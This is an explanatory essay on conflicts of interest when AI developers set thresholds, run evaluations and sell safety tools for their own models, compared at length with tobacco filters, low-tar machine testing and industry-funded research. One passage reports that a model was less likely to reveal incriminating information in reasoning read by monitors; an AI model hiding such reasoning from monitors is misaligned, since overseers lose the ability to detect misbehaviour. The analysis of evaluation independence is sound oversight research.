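# Conflicts of interest when AI developers supply their own safety tools and evaluations

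## What the conflict of interest is

The companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also do much of the work to assess how dangerous those models are and make them safer. These frontier developers write the safety rules they follow, build and run many of the tests, and sell or fund some of the protective tools. The public relies on them to do this work honestly and well, but their revenue and release dates depend partly on the results. This is a conflict of interest, a problem that medicine and accounting have long struggled with.

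OpenAI did all of these jobs within a month when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The danger threshold came from its own safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI first published this policy, called the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a stated goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

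By 1 September the company had decided that Astra had. It relied on expert assessments and on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because that material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In the same document, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI itself judged the safeguards good enough for release.

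OpenAI released the model two days later. On the same day, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. It had expanded Daybreak, its line of cyber-defence models and tools, on 10 August, three days after the first warning about Astra. The title of that announcement, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), makes the sales pitch plain. Customers outside the subsidy pay by the token, the small unit of text in which AI companies bill. In *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, Forrester told security chiefs to budget for higher costs.

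So the same company set the threshold, built the test, ran it, reported the result and sold the defence. There is no sign of misconduct, and some of what OpenAI did went against its commercial interest. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and said that it would bring in government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. On release day, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. But a reader of these documents cannot tell whether someone with nothing to sell would have set the same threshold, built the same test or reached the same verdict.

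### Primary and secondary interests

In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined conflicts of interest for doctors and medical researchers in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. It defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement or actions about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

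When a frontier developer tests its own model, the primary interest is an accurate account of what the model can do and the safety of the people it could harm. The secondary interests are revenue, a timely release and the developer's competitive position.

Rules on conflicts of interest usually concentrate on money. The committee's reason for this focus was that money is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or loyalty, though it did not think money was necessarily more corrupting. Non-financial interests matter in AI too. Some organisations outside a developer test its models or review its safety claims. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of these outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long put money and people into AI risk.

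Under the National Academies definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. People told they have one tend to take offence and point to their record, but the committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Many of the people a decision affects also cannot judge the work behind it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This is a problem for a better objection, that critics should judge the work and leave the worker's finances alone. The problem fits AI rather well, since a hospital that depends on OpenAI's judgement of Astra's safeguards cannot check that judgement in advance.

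Some hard choices in this field involve no conflict of interest. The committee distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties collide and neither is clearly secondary. OpenAI faces a conflict of obligation when it decides how much of Astra's skill to offer to defenders. That decision would be hard even for an official who owned no shares, because the access that helps a person fix flaws would also help a person exploit them.

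### Owning the remedy, owning the measure, paying the checker

Complaints that AI companies are "marking their own homework" usually run together three arrangements that work differently and need different cures.

A maker may sell both a hazardous product and a risk-reduction product, meaning anything sold or offered as lowering the harm of another product. Daybreak is a clear case, since demand for cyber defence grows as AI models get better at attack. The risk reduction can also be part of the hazardous product. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes one underlying model in two forms. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in both fields, which Anthropic says allow it to offer the model to everyone. Because the safeguards open the larger market, Anthropic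 has a commercial reason to find them adequate.

A developer with no safety product to sell still has a conflict of interest if it controls how its own model is measured, by choosing the threshold, writing the test and deciding how hard to push the model during it. The effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and too little of it can make a dangerous model look harmless. The developer can also revise the measure. OpenAI (2026) noted on 22 September in Astra's system card, its published report on the model's safety tests, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits. It gave Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. OpenAI was open about the revision, but it still made the decision to revise.

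A developer may also pay an outside organisation to test its models. OpenAI described its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The outside organisation uses its own methods, so its measurements may be independent, but the developer is still the client and has a say in what is published.

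OpenAI would still define the Critical threshold if it sold Daybreak. It would also still decide what score counts as dangerous and whether the safeguards are enough, even if an outside evaluator ran every test of Astra.

Any of these arrangements can affect the research agenda, measurement, the framing of the problem, and regulation. A maker tends to fund remedies that use its product. For example, part of the help that OpenAI gives to maintainers of open-source software comes as credits for its own models. Measurements can mislead, as they did with low-tar cigarettes, which delivered less tar to smoking machines than to many smokers. The framing of the problem can shift too. On its page for *Daybreak*, OpenAI advertises "The defense the AI era demands", which attributes the danger to the era and presents buying more AI as the answer. In regulation, the people subject to a rule often help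 write it. George Loewenstein, an economist who studies conflicts of interest, said in a Carnegie Mellon University account that the medical and financial industries have generally "made their own rules".

### Bias without bad faith

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether an honest expert can notice a conflict and set it aside. It reports three experiments, the first on working auditors.

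In one experiment, 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgement. In one case, a company buys a majority share in a loss-making football team for $200 million and records $212 million of goodwill, an asset representing the part of a purchase price that more tangible assets don't explain. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying in. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. They also valued the disputed items more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

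Eight percentage points is a modest gap, and the experiment had no neutral group, so some of the gap could come from extra caution on the investor's behalf. But the circumstances should have helped the auditors resist bias. There was no real client, and no money depended on their answers. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The firm had recently hired all of them from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and several worried about how the collapse reflected on them.

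The second experiment tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to be accurate. The researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for either side, and had them bargain over a fictional company. The agents first advised their own side openly. Then each wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, with a bonus for coming within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had swayed them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but they were $4.2 million below the experts.

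Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some could hope for future business from their client. These differences did not significantly affect the private valuations. In a third experiment, every agent received the flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agent and client knew each other, from never meeting to a few minutes of friendly talk. The gap appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and closeness made no significant difference. When the agents could bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', 57% did so and 25% would have won.

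Each experiment had 56 agents and a few dollars at stake, so the results cannot show that large sums or old friendships are harmless. The volunteers were playing a role and, unlike real auditors, did not risk prosecution for fraud. The two experiments do support the claim that taking a side, even for a flat fee, can be enough to change a person's private opinion. An earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), used the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without noticing.

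OpenAI's rule that no payment depends on an assessor's findings removes one incentive for bias, but the flat-fee agents leaned towards their clients even without that incentive. The auditors' cases were ambiguous by design, which suggests that bias in AI testing is most likely where testers have to use judgement. It is clear whether an attack program runs, but deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard that OpenAI applied to Astra, is entirely a matter of judgement.

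### The case for developer-built safety work

Developers have good reasons to do much of this work themselves, partly because some protective tools need access to the inside of the model. Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal activity, is impossible for researchers who can only type questions and read answers. Safeguards that read this activity need the same access. OpenAI added such detectors to GPT-5.6 to catch cyber abuse, and SC Media describes a two-stage version at Anthropic, in which one program screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse and another makes the final decision on anything flagged. A company could give outsiders this level of access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside the developer, although researchers told NPR that OpenAI's version fell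 far short of its promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Expertise is also scarce. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and alter, OpenAI wanted to test how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and skill for that experiment, so it ran the experiment itself and asked outside assessors to criticise the method. Their comments changed the final procedure. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few outside bodies could staff such a team, and there is no agreed standard yet for a rigorous audit.

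Developers can also move fast. OpenAI published its first warning about Astra the day after it reached its conclusion, based on evidence from the previous few days, and said it was pausing internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. An outside body would first have had to learn that the model existed. The tools can also do good, whoever profits from them. According to OpenAI's page for Daybreak, its programme for open-source software, the programme has produced 263 fixes, of which maintainers have accepted 143.

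Another argument is fairness. Environmental law has the principle that the polluter pays, and by the same reasoning a company that creates a risk should pay to reduce it. If developers did no safety work, taxpayers, charities and the people at risk would have to pay instead. This is a strong argument for making developers pay, but it does not establish who should choose the tests or judge the results. A government could charge developers a levy and give the money to testers whom the developers neither select nor supervise. The arguments from access, skill and speed do favour having the developer's own staff do the work. They are strongest for building tools and running difficult experiments, and much weaker for the final decision that a model is safe enough to sell.

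## Cigarette filters, low-tar brands and the machine test

For about half a century, American cigarette companies sold risk reduction as a feature of the hazardous product itself. Filters, and later "light" and low-tar brands, appealed to smokers who worried about cancer, and these cigarettes got reassuring scores on an official test. Smokers who switched gained little or nothing. Internal documents that lawsuits forced the companies to release showed that the companies had understood why long before most health officials did.

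In 1950 a paper in *The Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed earlier evidence that smoking was linked to lung cancer. In 1953 the presidents of five companies, including Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, met to plan a response and hired a public relations firm. The presidents agreed that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's, whether because of a special filter or for any other reason. The firm's planning memo, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), referred to cancer as "you-know-what". On 4 January 1954 the companies ran full-page newspaper advertisements across the country, titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they said that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that more research was needed. The companies held to that position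 for more than forty years.

Meanwhile, tobacco companies were selling filtered cigarettes. Lorillard launched its Kent brand in 1952 with a "Micronite" filter, which it advertised as health protection. Until 1956, that filter contained crocidolite, a form of asbestos that causes cancer. Filter brands grew from roughly 1% of American cigarette sales in 1952 to about half by 1960.

A company that denied smoking was harmful could hardly explain what the filter was for, so its advertising had to imply it. People inside the companies could be more direct. A 1956 memo to Philip Morris's most senior executives proposed letting air into the filter to dilute the smoke, as a "counter-attack" on claims that smoking was unhealthy.

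### The industry's research council

In 1954 the companies also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm, had persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024), a review of this history, the companies wanted to amplify scientists who doubted the link with disease and to keep a controversy going among researchers. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that Robert Hockett, the committee's associate scientific director, had already done similar work for a foundation that sugar producers created in 1943 to fund research supporting their position.

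Much of the council's ordinary grant money went to respectable work on the general biology of cancer, including genetics and viruses, and little went to finding out whether cigarettes caused the disease. The council also paid for "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and expert witnesses for court cases. The trial judge Gladys Kessler (2006) documented in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* that the companies' executives and lawyers directed this joint research.

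The online reference work Tobacco in Australia lists how companies in several countries used such bodies. Companies could cite inconclusive studies to call for more research, and could use research on air pollution or badly ventilated buildings to draw attention away from smoking. In the 1970s, Philip Morris secretly bought a German laboratory that later published research suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea.

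Even an honest study of viruses and cancer helped the tobacco companies, because it added a rival explanation and made it look uncertain whether smoking was the cause. The bias lay mainly in which questions got funded, so peer review of the finished papers would not have caught it.

Some industry-funded research did reach conclusions the companies didn't want. In 1977 a Philip Morris lawyer sent the company's president a "warning" that a project several companies had jointly sponsored had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. The industry kept calling the dangers unproven. The council lasted until 1998, when a legal settlement with most US states dissolved it. Kessler's ruling later barred the companies from re-creating it in another form (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*).

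### How the machine smoked

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising in the United States, had worried about cigarette companies' claims since the 1950s. In 1966 it told the companies they could state a cigarette's tar and nicotine content if they measured it by a standard procedure, the Cambridge Filter Method, and made no health claims. On 1 August 1967 it announced that it would run the test itself.

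The machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once every 60 seconds until the cigarette had burned down to 23 millimetres, or to 3 millimetres beyond the filter's paper wrap if it had a filter. Technicians then weighed the tar and nicotine it had collected. The puff settings came from the industry. *Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney, 2001) traces them to a 1936 paper by tobacco researchers, who chose them arbitrarily when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size.

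Manufacturers could improve a cigarette's score in several ways without making it safer. If the paper burned faster, the machine had time for fewer puffs. Twelve best-selling Canadian brands went from 9.8 puffs per cigarette in 1969 to 8.8 in 1974, while their tar rating fell from 22 milligrams to 19. A longer filter wrap made the machine stop sooner, although a smoker could still burn the tobacco under the wrap.

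The most important change was ventilation. Manufacturers punched one or more rings of tiny holes in the filter, so that each puff drew in air along with the smoke. When researchers tested 32 American brands in the late 1990s, the share of air in a puff ranged from none to 83%. The tobacco had changed much less, so smokers could still get the nicotine if they puffed hard enough. The tobacco in brands with the lowest nicotine rating, 0.1 milligrams, contained between 8.7 and 11.2 milligrams of nicotine, close to the American average of 10.2.

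Smokers puffed harder than the test machine. Across 32 studies, their average puff was 43 millilitres, and they took one every 34 seconds. The ventilation holes in the filter were usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end, where lips or fingers could cover them. In one set of interviews, between 32% and 69% of smokers said they blocked the holes. The true share may have been higher, because a 1983 paper from the University of Mississippi describes smokers who denied blocking the holes and then did it in front of the researchers. The paper was preserved in Philip Morris's files and is excerpted in OxyRomandie's *Internal tobacco industry documents related to ventilated filters*.

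These adjustments are called compensation. Smokers change how they smoke, mostly without noticing, until they get the amount of nicotine they need, and they inhale tar along with it.

Kozlowski and colleagues give a simple formula for how much bigger a puff must be to cancel the ventilation. If *d* is the percentage of air in the puff, then:

extra puff volume (%) = *d* / (100 − *d*) × 100

For Marlboro Lights, the best-selling light cigarette, *d* was 23, so a machine puff of 35 millilitres held about 27 millilitres of smoke and 8 of air. The formula gives 23 / 77 × 100, or about 30%. A puff that much larger, about 45 millilitres, delivered as much smoke as the machine would have drawn from the same cigarette without holes, and is barely more than the average human puff. A smoker who already took 45-millilitre puffs on an unventilated cigarette would have needed puffs of nearly 60 millilitres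 to get the same smoke from the light one, which Kozlowski and colleagues still call easy.

Carlton was an extremely ventilated brand, with air making up 83% of each puff. By the same calculation, a smoker would need an impossible 206-millilitre puff to make up the whole difference, so bigger puffs alone might not cancel out all of the reduction in Carlton's rating. But smokers could also puff more often or cover the holes. In two Philip Morris studies, each of a single smoker, the smoker drew nearly 1,400 millilitres from one Carlton, almost five times as much as the machine would have.

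Manufacturers' scores still kept improving. The average tar rating of American cigarettes, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Cigarettes rated at 15 milligrams or less were conventionally called low-tar, and their market share rose from 3.6% in 1970 to 44.8% in 1980, according to a 1996 report by the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency. By 2005 they made up more than four-fifths of sales.

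### What the companies kept from the regulator

In July 1967, Philip Morris noted in an internal memo that smokers would probably cover some of the ventilation holes and the machine would not. On 11 August, ten days after the FTC announced its testing programme, the company's vice president for research wrote that the machine data appeared to be "erroneous and misleading", because a person takes a larger puff and gets about the same amount of smoke. Both memos appear in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (2008), filed in a Supreme Court case about light cigarettes.

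By 1974 Philip Morris had a better instrument than the government did, a "Smoker Simulator" that could copy exactly how a particular person smoked a particular cigarette. In a 1975 study based on this machine, smokers of regular Marlboros took larger puffs when they smoked Marlboro Lights and got just as much smoke. A 1972 R.J. Reynolds memo had already concluded that a low-tar cigarette "offers zero advantage to the smoker".

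At least one industry researcher saw commercial possibilities in the gap between machine readings and what smokers took in. In a 1978 document, the researcher explained that combining filter holes with paper that let in little air would let smokers get more tar by puffing faster. The company could then offer a cigarette that tested as low-tar on the machine but gave smokers an amount closer to the middle of the range, which the researcher called a "marketing opportunity". With porous paper and no holes, the effect would be reversed, and smokers would not benefit from puffing harder. So the industry knew of a design that made compensation difficult, and knew why smokers would dislike it.

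The FTC asked about the problem more than once. In the early 1980s it found that Barclay, a Brown & Williamson brand, gave people substantially more tar than cigarettes with the same rating because smokers squashed its air channels. It then asked for evidence on compensation in general. Philip Morris argued that compensation was irrelevant, assured the commission that smokers did not block the vents on its own cigarettes, and did not hand over its studies. In 1998, in joint comments with three other companies, it still called compensation "hypothesized" and the evidence for it "highly equivocal."

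The leading manufacturers also avoided a binding rule. When the FTC proposed in 1970 to require tar and nicotine figures in advertisements, the companies offered to print the figures voluntarily. The FTC suspended its plan and never revived it. The terms "light" and "low tar" still had no official definition.

The FTC sold no cigarettes and took no payment for good scores. Its independence was not enough, because manufacturers knew how the test differed from real smoking and could design cigarettes to do well on it (AI developers can likewise come to know the tests their models will face). The FTC would also have needed access to the companies' research, or the means to repeat it.

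### Did health officials make the same mistake?

The companies had a respectable defence, because health officials wanted lower tar too. In 1966 the US Public Health Service stated that the weight of the evidence "strongly suggests" that less tar and nicotine means less harm. The FTC acknowledged from the start, in its 1967 announcement, that no two people smoke alike, and hoped only that a standard test would let smokers compare brands. The National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help it plan a less hazardous cigarette because it assumed they wanted one, and because they had the expertise in making cigarettes that it lacked. This argument from expertise was reasonable, and much the same argument supports safety work by AI developers today.

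Officials had also considered whether smokers compensated for the lower tar. In 1967, a group of scientists convened by the Surgeon General advised that smokers who switched to low-tar brands generally smoked no more cigarettes than before, and perhaps fewer. But this advice concerned the number and length of cigarettes and did not account for how people smoked each one.

The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), known as Monograph 13, combined studies of disease with extensive material from the tobacco companies' own files, a first for the series. Its expert panel found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. People who switched to low-tar brands had not significantly reduced their risk of disease. Switching gave them a false sense of safety and may even have contributed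 to the rise in lung cancer among long-term smokers. Monograph 13 concedes in its opening chapter that health authorities "dramatically underestimated" manufacturers' ability to design cigarettes that scored low on the machine but delivered much more to people. David Burns, the monograph's senior editor, told CancerNetwork that this was "the perfect cigarette" from the industry's point of view.

The good-faith argument explains why officials endorsed the test in 1966 better than it explains why the test lasted so long. By 1981, federal health officials were warning that smokers might inhale more deeply when they switched to low-tar brands, and that the machine figures did not match the doses people received. The companies opposed the changes the FTC proposed in 1997, but officials share the blame for the delay because public health agencies also asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific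 review.

It is a poor defence for the companies, because they had evidence against the test within days of the FTC's announcement and kept it from the people who relied on the test. Independent researchers did not have that evidence and took years to establish what Philip Morris already knew.

### The ruling, the withdrawal and the ban

The US government sued the major manufacturers under a racketeering law in 1999. After a nine-month trial, Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She found that they had marketed light and low-tar cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that these did not meaningfully reduce the risk, and that they had suppressed what they knew about compensation. William Farone, whom Philip Morris had hired in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, testified that his supervisors had tried to prevent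 any public acknowledgement of compensation.

Kessler based her finding of fraud on what the companies said about the products they sold. She found that the government had not proved its claim that they deliberately held back safer designs they could feasibly have sold.

She barred them from using words such as "light" and "mild" and ordered them to publish corrective statements in newspapers, on television and on their websites, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. The companies kept their past profits because an appeals court had ruled during the trial that the racketeering law did not allow the government to recover them.

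On appeal, the companies argued that the FTC had approved the labels. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in May 2009 because the FTC had accepted only factual statements of tar and nicotine and had never endorsed the word "light". The companies also compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, arguing that everyone knows eating enough of them still makes a person fat. The judges rejected the comparison because people can count the cookies they eat but adjust how they smoke largely without knowing it.

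By then the FTC had withdrawn its 1966 guidance. It explained in the Federal Register (2008) that the ratings were poor predictors of how much tar and nicotine smokers took in, and did not even help them compare brands. The four largest domestic manufacturers objected. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would measure its cigarettes in its own way. The concern about losing a common standard was fair, but the existing one had been misleading people for forty years.

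In the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009, Congress banned "light", "low", "mild" and similar descriptions used without the Food and Drug Administration's permission. The ban took effect a year later. The European Union's earlier ban also covered trademarks, so Japan Tobacco could no longer sell its Mild Seven brand there under that name, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *"Light" and "Low-Tar" Cigarettes* (2010). In the United States, Philip Morris changed the name of Marlboro Lights to Marlboro Gold.

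The American ban prohibited descriptors such as "light" and "low" but still allowed ventilation holes in filters. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a 2024 study of Australian cigarettes, notes that people who smoke ventilated brands still compensate, and that the industry never achieved the reduced-risk cigarette it had long promoted. Cigarette companies now promote heated tobacco and e-cigarettes as reduced-risk products.

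## Reduced-risk nicotine products owned by cigarette companies

Nicotine keeps people smoking, but most smoking-related disease comes from inhaling smoke from burning tobacco. Tobacco harm reduction means encouraging smokers who can't or won't give up nicotine to get it from a less dangerous product. E-cigarettes heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, and heated tobacco devices warm tobacco without burning it. Other products, such as nicotine pouches and snus (a moist tobacco from Sweden), go in the mouth.

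Reduced-risk nicotine products are a sounder idea than light cigarettes were. Smokers could cancel the benefit of a ventilated filter by puffing harder, but someone using a nicotine pouch inhales no smoke. The conflict of interest remains, because cigarette companies own many of the leading brands. Cigarettes still bring in about 80% of the multinational tobacco companies' revenue, according to *Pharmaceuticalisation as the tobacco industry’s endgame* (Hendlin, Han and Ling, 2024). Unlike filters, these products may be a real remedy, so people can go wrong either by believing too much of what the companies claim or by rejecting something useful because of who sells it.

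### Premier's search for a medical endorsement

R.J. Reynolds began test-marketing the first heated cigarette, Premier, in the United States in 1988. Smokers disliked its taste and smell and found it hard to use. The company withdrew it within months, after spending $300 million. In *Invisible smoke*, Elias and Ling (2018) used 196 documents, mostly from the company's files, to reconstruct how R.J. Reynolds tried to get doctors and scientists to speak up for Premier.

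Because the law restricted health claims, Reynolds called Premier "cleaner" and insisted in an internal memo that this was "not a therapeutic claim". The head of its West German business advised the company's scientists to talk to policymakers about tar but avoid discussing nicotine and carbon monoxide. Reynolds also briefed medical school deans, science writers and politicians individually.

Ten of the company's scientists, including the toxicologist Donald deBethizy, compared Premier with an ordinary cigarette and reported lower levels of every chemical they measured except formaldehyde. Two leading American medical journals rejected the paper. *The Lancet* in Britain also rejected it, but its editor called the work "a substantial study" and proposed an editorial on Premier if another journal published the paper. Another journal did so in 1990, and deBethizy wrote to *The Lancet* to ask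 for the editorial.

An unsigned article published in May 1991 described Premier as a "near-perfect low tar cigarette". It urged the British government to promote products that supplied nicotine with as little tar as smokers would accept, and to give them tax advantages. Two historians attribute the article to Michael Russell, a psychiatrist who was among the first to identify nicotine as the cause of smokers' addiction. Russell knew that smokers tend to smoke more intensely when a cigarette supplies less nicotine, and he had argued for years that a safer cigarette should cut tar without cutting nicotine.

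Russell also had ties to the industry. He had taken £55,000 from British American Tobacco for a study of such cigarettes. In 1988 he asked Reynolds for 3,000 Premiers to test on smokers. When British customs held up the shipment, he suggested paying the fees himself, having Reynolds reimburse him and then "losing" the records. In January 1991, four months before the editorial, he proposed that Reynolds fund further Premier studies.

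Elias and Ling found no evidence that Reynolds contributed to the content of the editorial. Russell probably believed its argument, since he made nearly the same one under his own name that month, about a nicotine nasal spray and lozenge. The harm was to readers of *The Lancet*, who could not weigh his ties to the company because they did not know who had written the editorial. Reynolds certainly saw its value. DeBethizy and a colleague cited it in a letter to the company's president about the market share that a cigarette "uniquely perceived" as less hazardous could win. In 1993 the research director told Russell that selling such a product would depend on "more rational scientists, like yourself, speaking up".

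### A business that competes with itself

Philip Morris brought out its own heated product, Accord, in 1998. Its international business, Philip Morris International (PMI), became a separate company in 2008 and launched a heated tobacco device called IQOS in 2014. *Heated Tobacco Products*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, the University of Bath's website that monitors the industry, reports that IQOS is allegedly a reworked Accord. By early 2018 all but one of the multinational cigarette companies sold heated tobacco.

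Cigarette companies also entered the market by buying all or part of other companies. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, acquired 35% of the e-cigarette maker Juul. PMI bought Swedish Match, the maker of ZYN nicotine pouches, in 2022, according to a PMI statement on Business Wire. Altria's chief executive told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2019 that e-cigarettes were likely to "cannibalize" its core customers, and that staying out of the new market would put its profits at risk.

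A Reynolds executive had expected Premier to take sales from the company's own cigarettes too, but thought it would take more from rivals' low-tar brands. That calculation shows how the companies' interests differ from smokers'. A smoker benefits most by giving up cigarettes completely, but a company can also profit when a smoker buys pouches for the office and cigarettes for the evening, or when someone who would have quit nicotine keeps using an e-cigarette. The company has reason to develop a safer product, but much less reason to find out whether customers use it in a way that makes them safer.

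### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

According to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of press coverage, Derek Yach, a former head of the World Health Organization's tobacco programme, announced the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in September 2017 to speed up the end of smoking. Philip Morris International (PMI) was the foundation's only funder and pledged $80 million a year for 12 years. *Heated tobacco products* links this funding to PMI's plans to expand the market for IQOS, its heated tobacco product, and repair its reputation.

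The WHO refused to work with the Foundation and advised governments to do the same. In January 2018 the deans of 17 North American schools of public health also refused to work with it. Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling had barred the American cigarette companies from re-creating the Council for Tobacco Research, their old joint research body, but neither that ruling nor the 1998 settlement bound PMI.

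The Foundation called itself independent and said it met published criteria for keeping tobacco companies out of research funding, but the researchers who wrote those criteria disagreed. *Paying lip service to publication ethics* (Legg, Legendre and Gilmore, 2021) quotes an outside analysis of the Foundation's founding documents, which concluded that Yach and the directors had some day-to-day freedom but that PMI had set the basic terms and could enforce them.

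Legg and colleagues, two of whom worked for groups that campaign against the industry, then followed the Foundation's attempts to publish research. The *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* banned work with tobacco industry funding in 2018, but in 2019 it announced a special issue on the WHO's tobacco treaty with Yach as guest editor. A public relations firm working for the Foundation had asked that Yach choose most of the contributors, "specifically our grantees", and the journal had agreed. The journal cancelled the issue when Legg and colleagues complained, and its managing editor said that it "didn't realize" PMI was a tobacco company.

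The Foundation had told the journal about PMI's funding but hadn't mentioned what PMI sells. Its vice president for communications also asked why the ban should cover the Foundation when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, gets money from the industry too. The cases differ because the law requires tobacco companies to pay the FDA and they don't choose how it spends the money, whereas PMI chose to create the Foundation and decided its purpose.

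Six months later the same journal began publishing another special issue, and two of its three guest editors came from a Foundation-funded centre at the University of Catania in Italy. When Legg and colleagues complained again, the journal agreed that one paper broke its rules but left it in place, partly because its authors had acknowledged their funding. Meanwhile, Yach's cancelled issue came out in *Drugs and Alcohol Today*, which had no such ban. Each of its nine papers had an author from the Foundation or one of its grantees. Seven mentioned a link to the Foundation, but only Yach's article identified PMI as the source of the money.

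The trouble was partly that the money passed through several organisations. PMI paid the Foundation, which paid a university spin-off company, which supported a research centre, which employed the author. An author could name the nearest funder without readers learning that the money came from PMI. Sometimes even the nearest funder was not named. An article on smoking during the pandemic declared that neither its author nor the research centre she directed had received tobacco money, but a *Correction* (2021) in the medical journal *BJGP Open* disclosed that the centre had received grants from the Foundation. According to leaked documents analysed in *Keep it a secret*, PMI's Japanese affiliate used a different intermediary, a contract research company, to fund a university study on quitting smoking. The academics did not declare the connection when they published.

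These cases can't show how often grantees hid their funding, because Legg and colleagues went looking for problems. In a broader study, *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) followed the Foundation for four years and found "marked similarities" with earlier industry efforts to influence science.

PMI ended the funding agreement in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million. STOP's *Tobacco Harm Reduction* (2024), a briefing from an industry watchdog, puts PMI's total payments at more than $400 million, less than half the original pledge, and estimates that the final payment could last seven years. The Foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and says that it no longer accepts money from tobacco companies. It still makes grants. In *Impact of Electronic Cigarette Use on the Oral Microbiota*,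 one author declares a 2026 scholarship from a British harm-reduction group funded by Global Action, and describes Global Action as an "independent" American non-profit. *Smoking Cessation Inertia in Diabetes Care* has almost the same wording. Readers who didn't know the organisation's old name would have no reason to connect it with PMI.

### Does industry money predict opinion?

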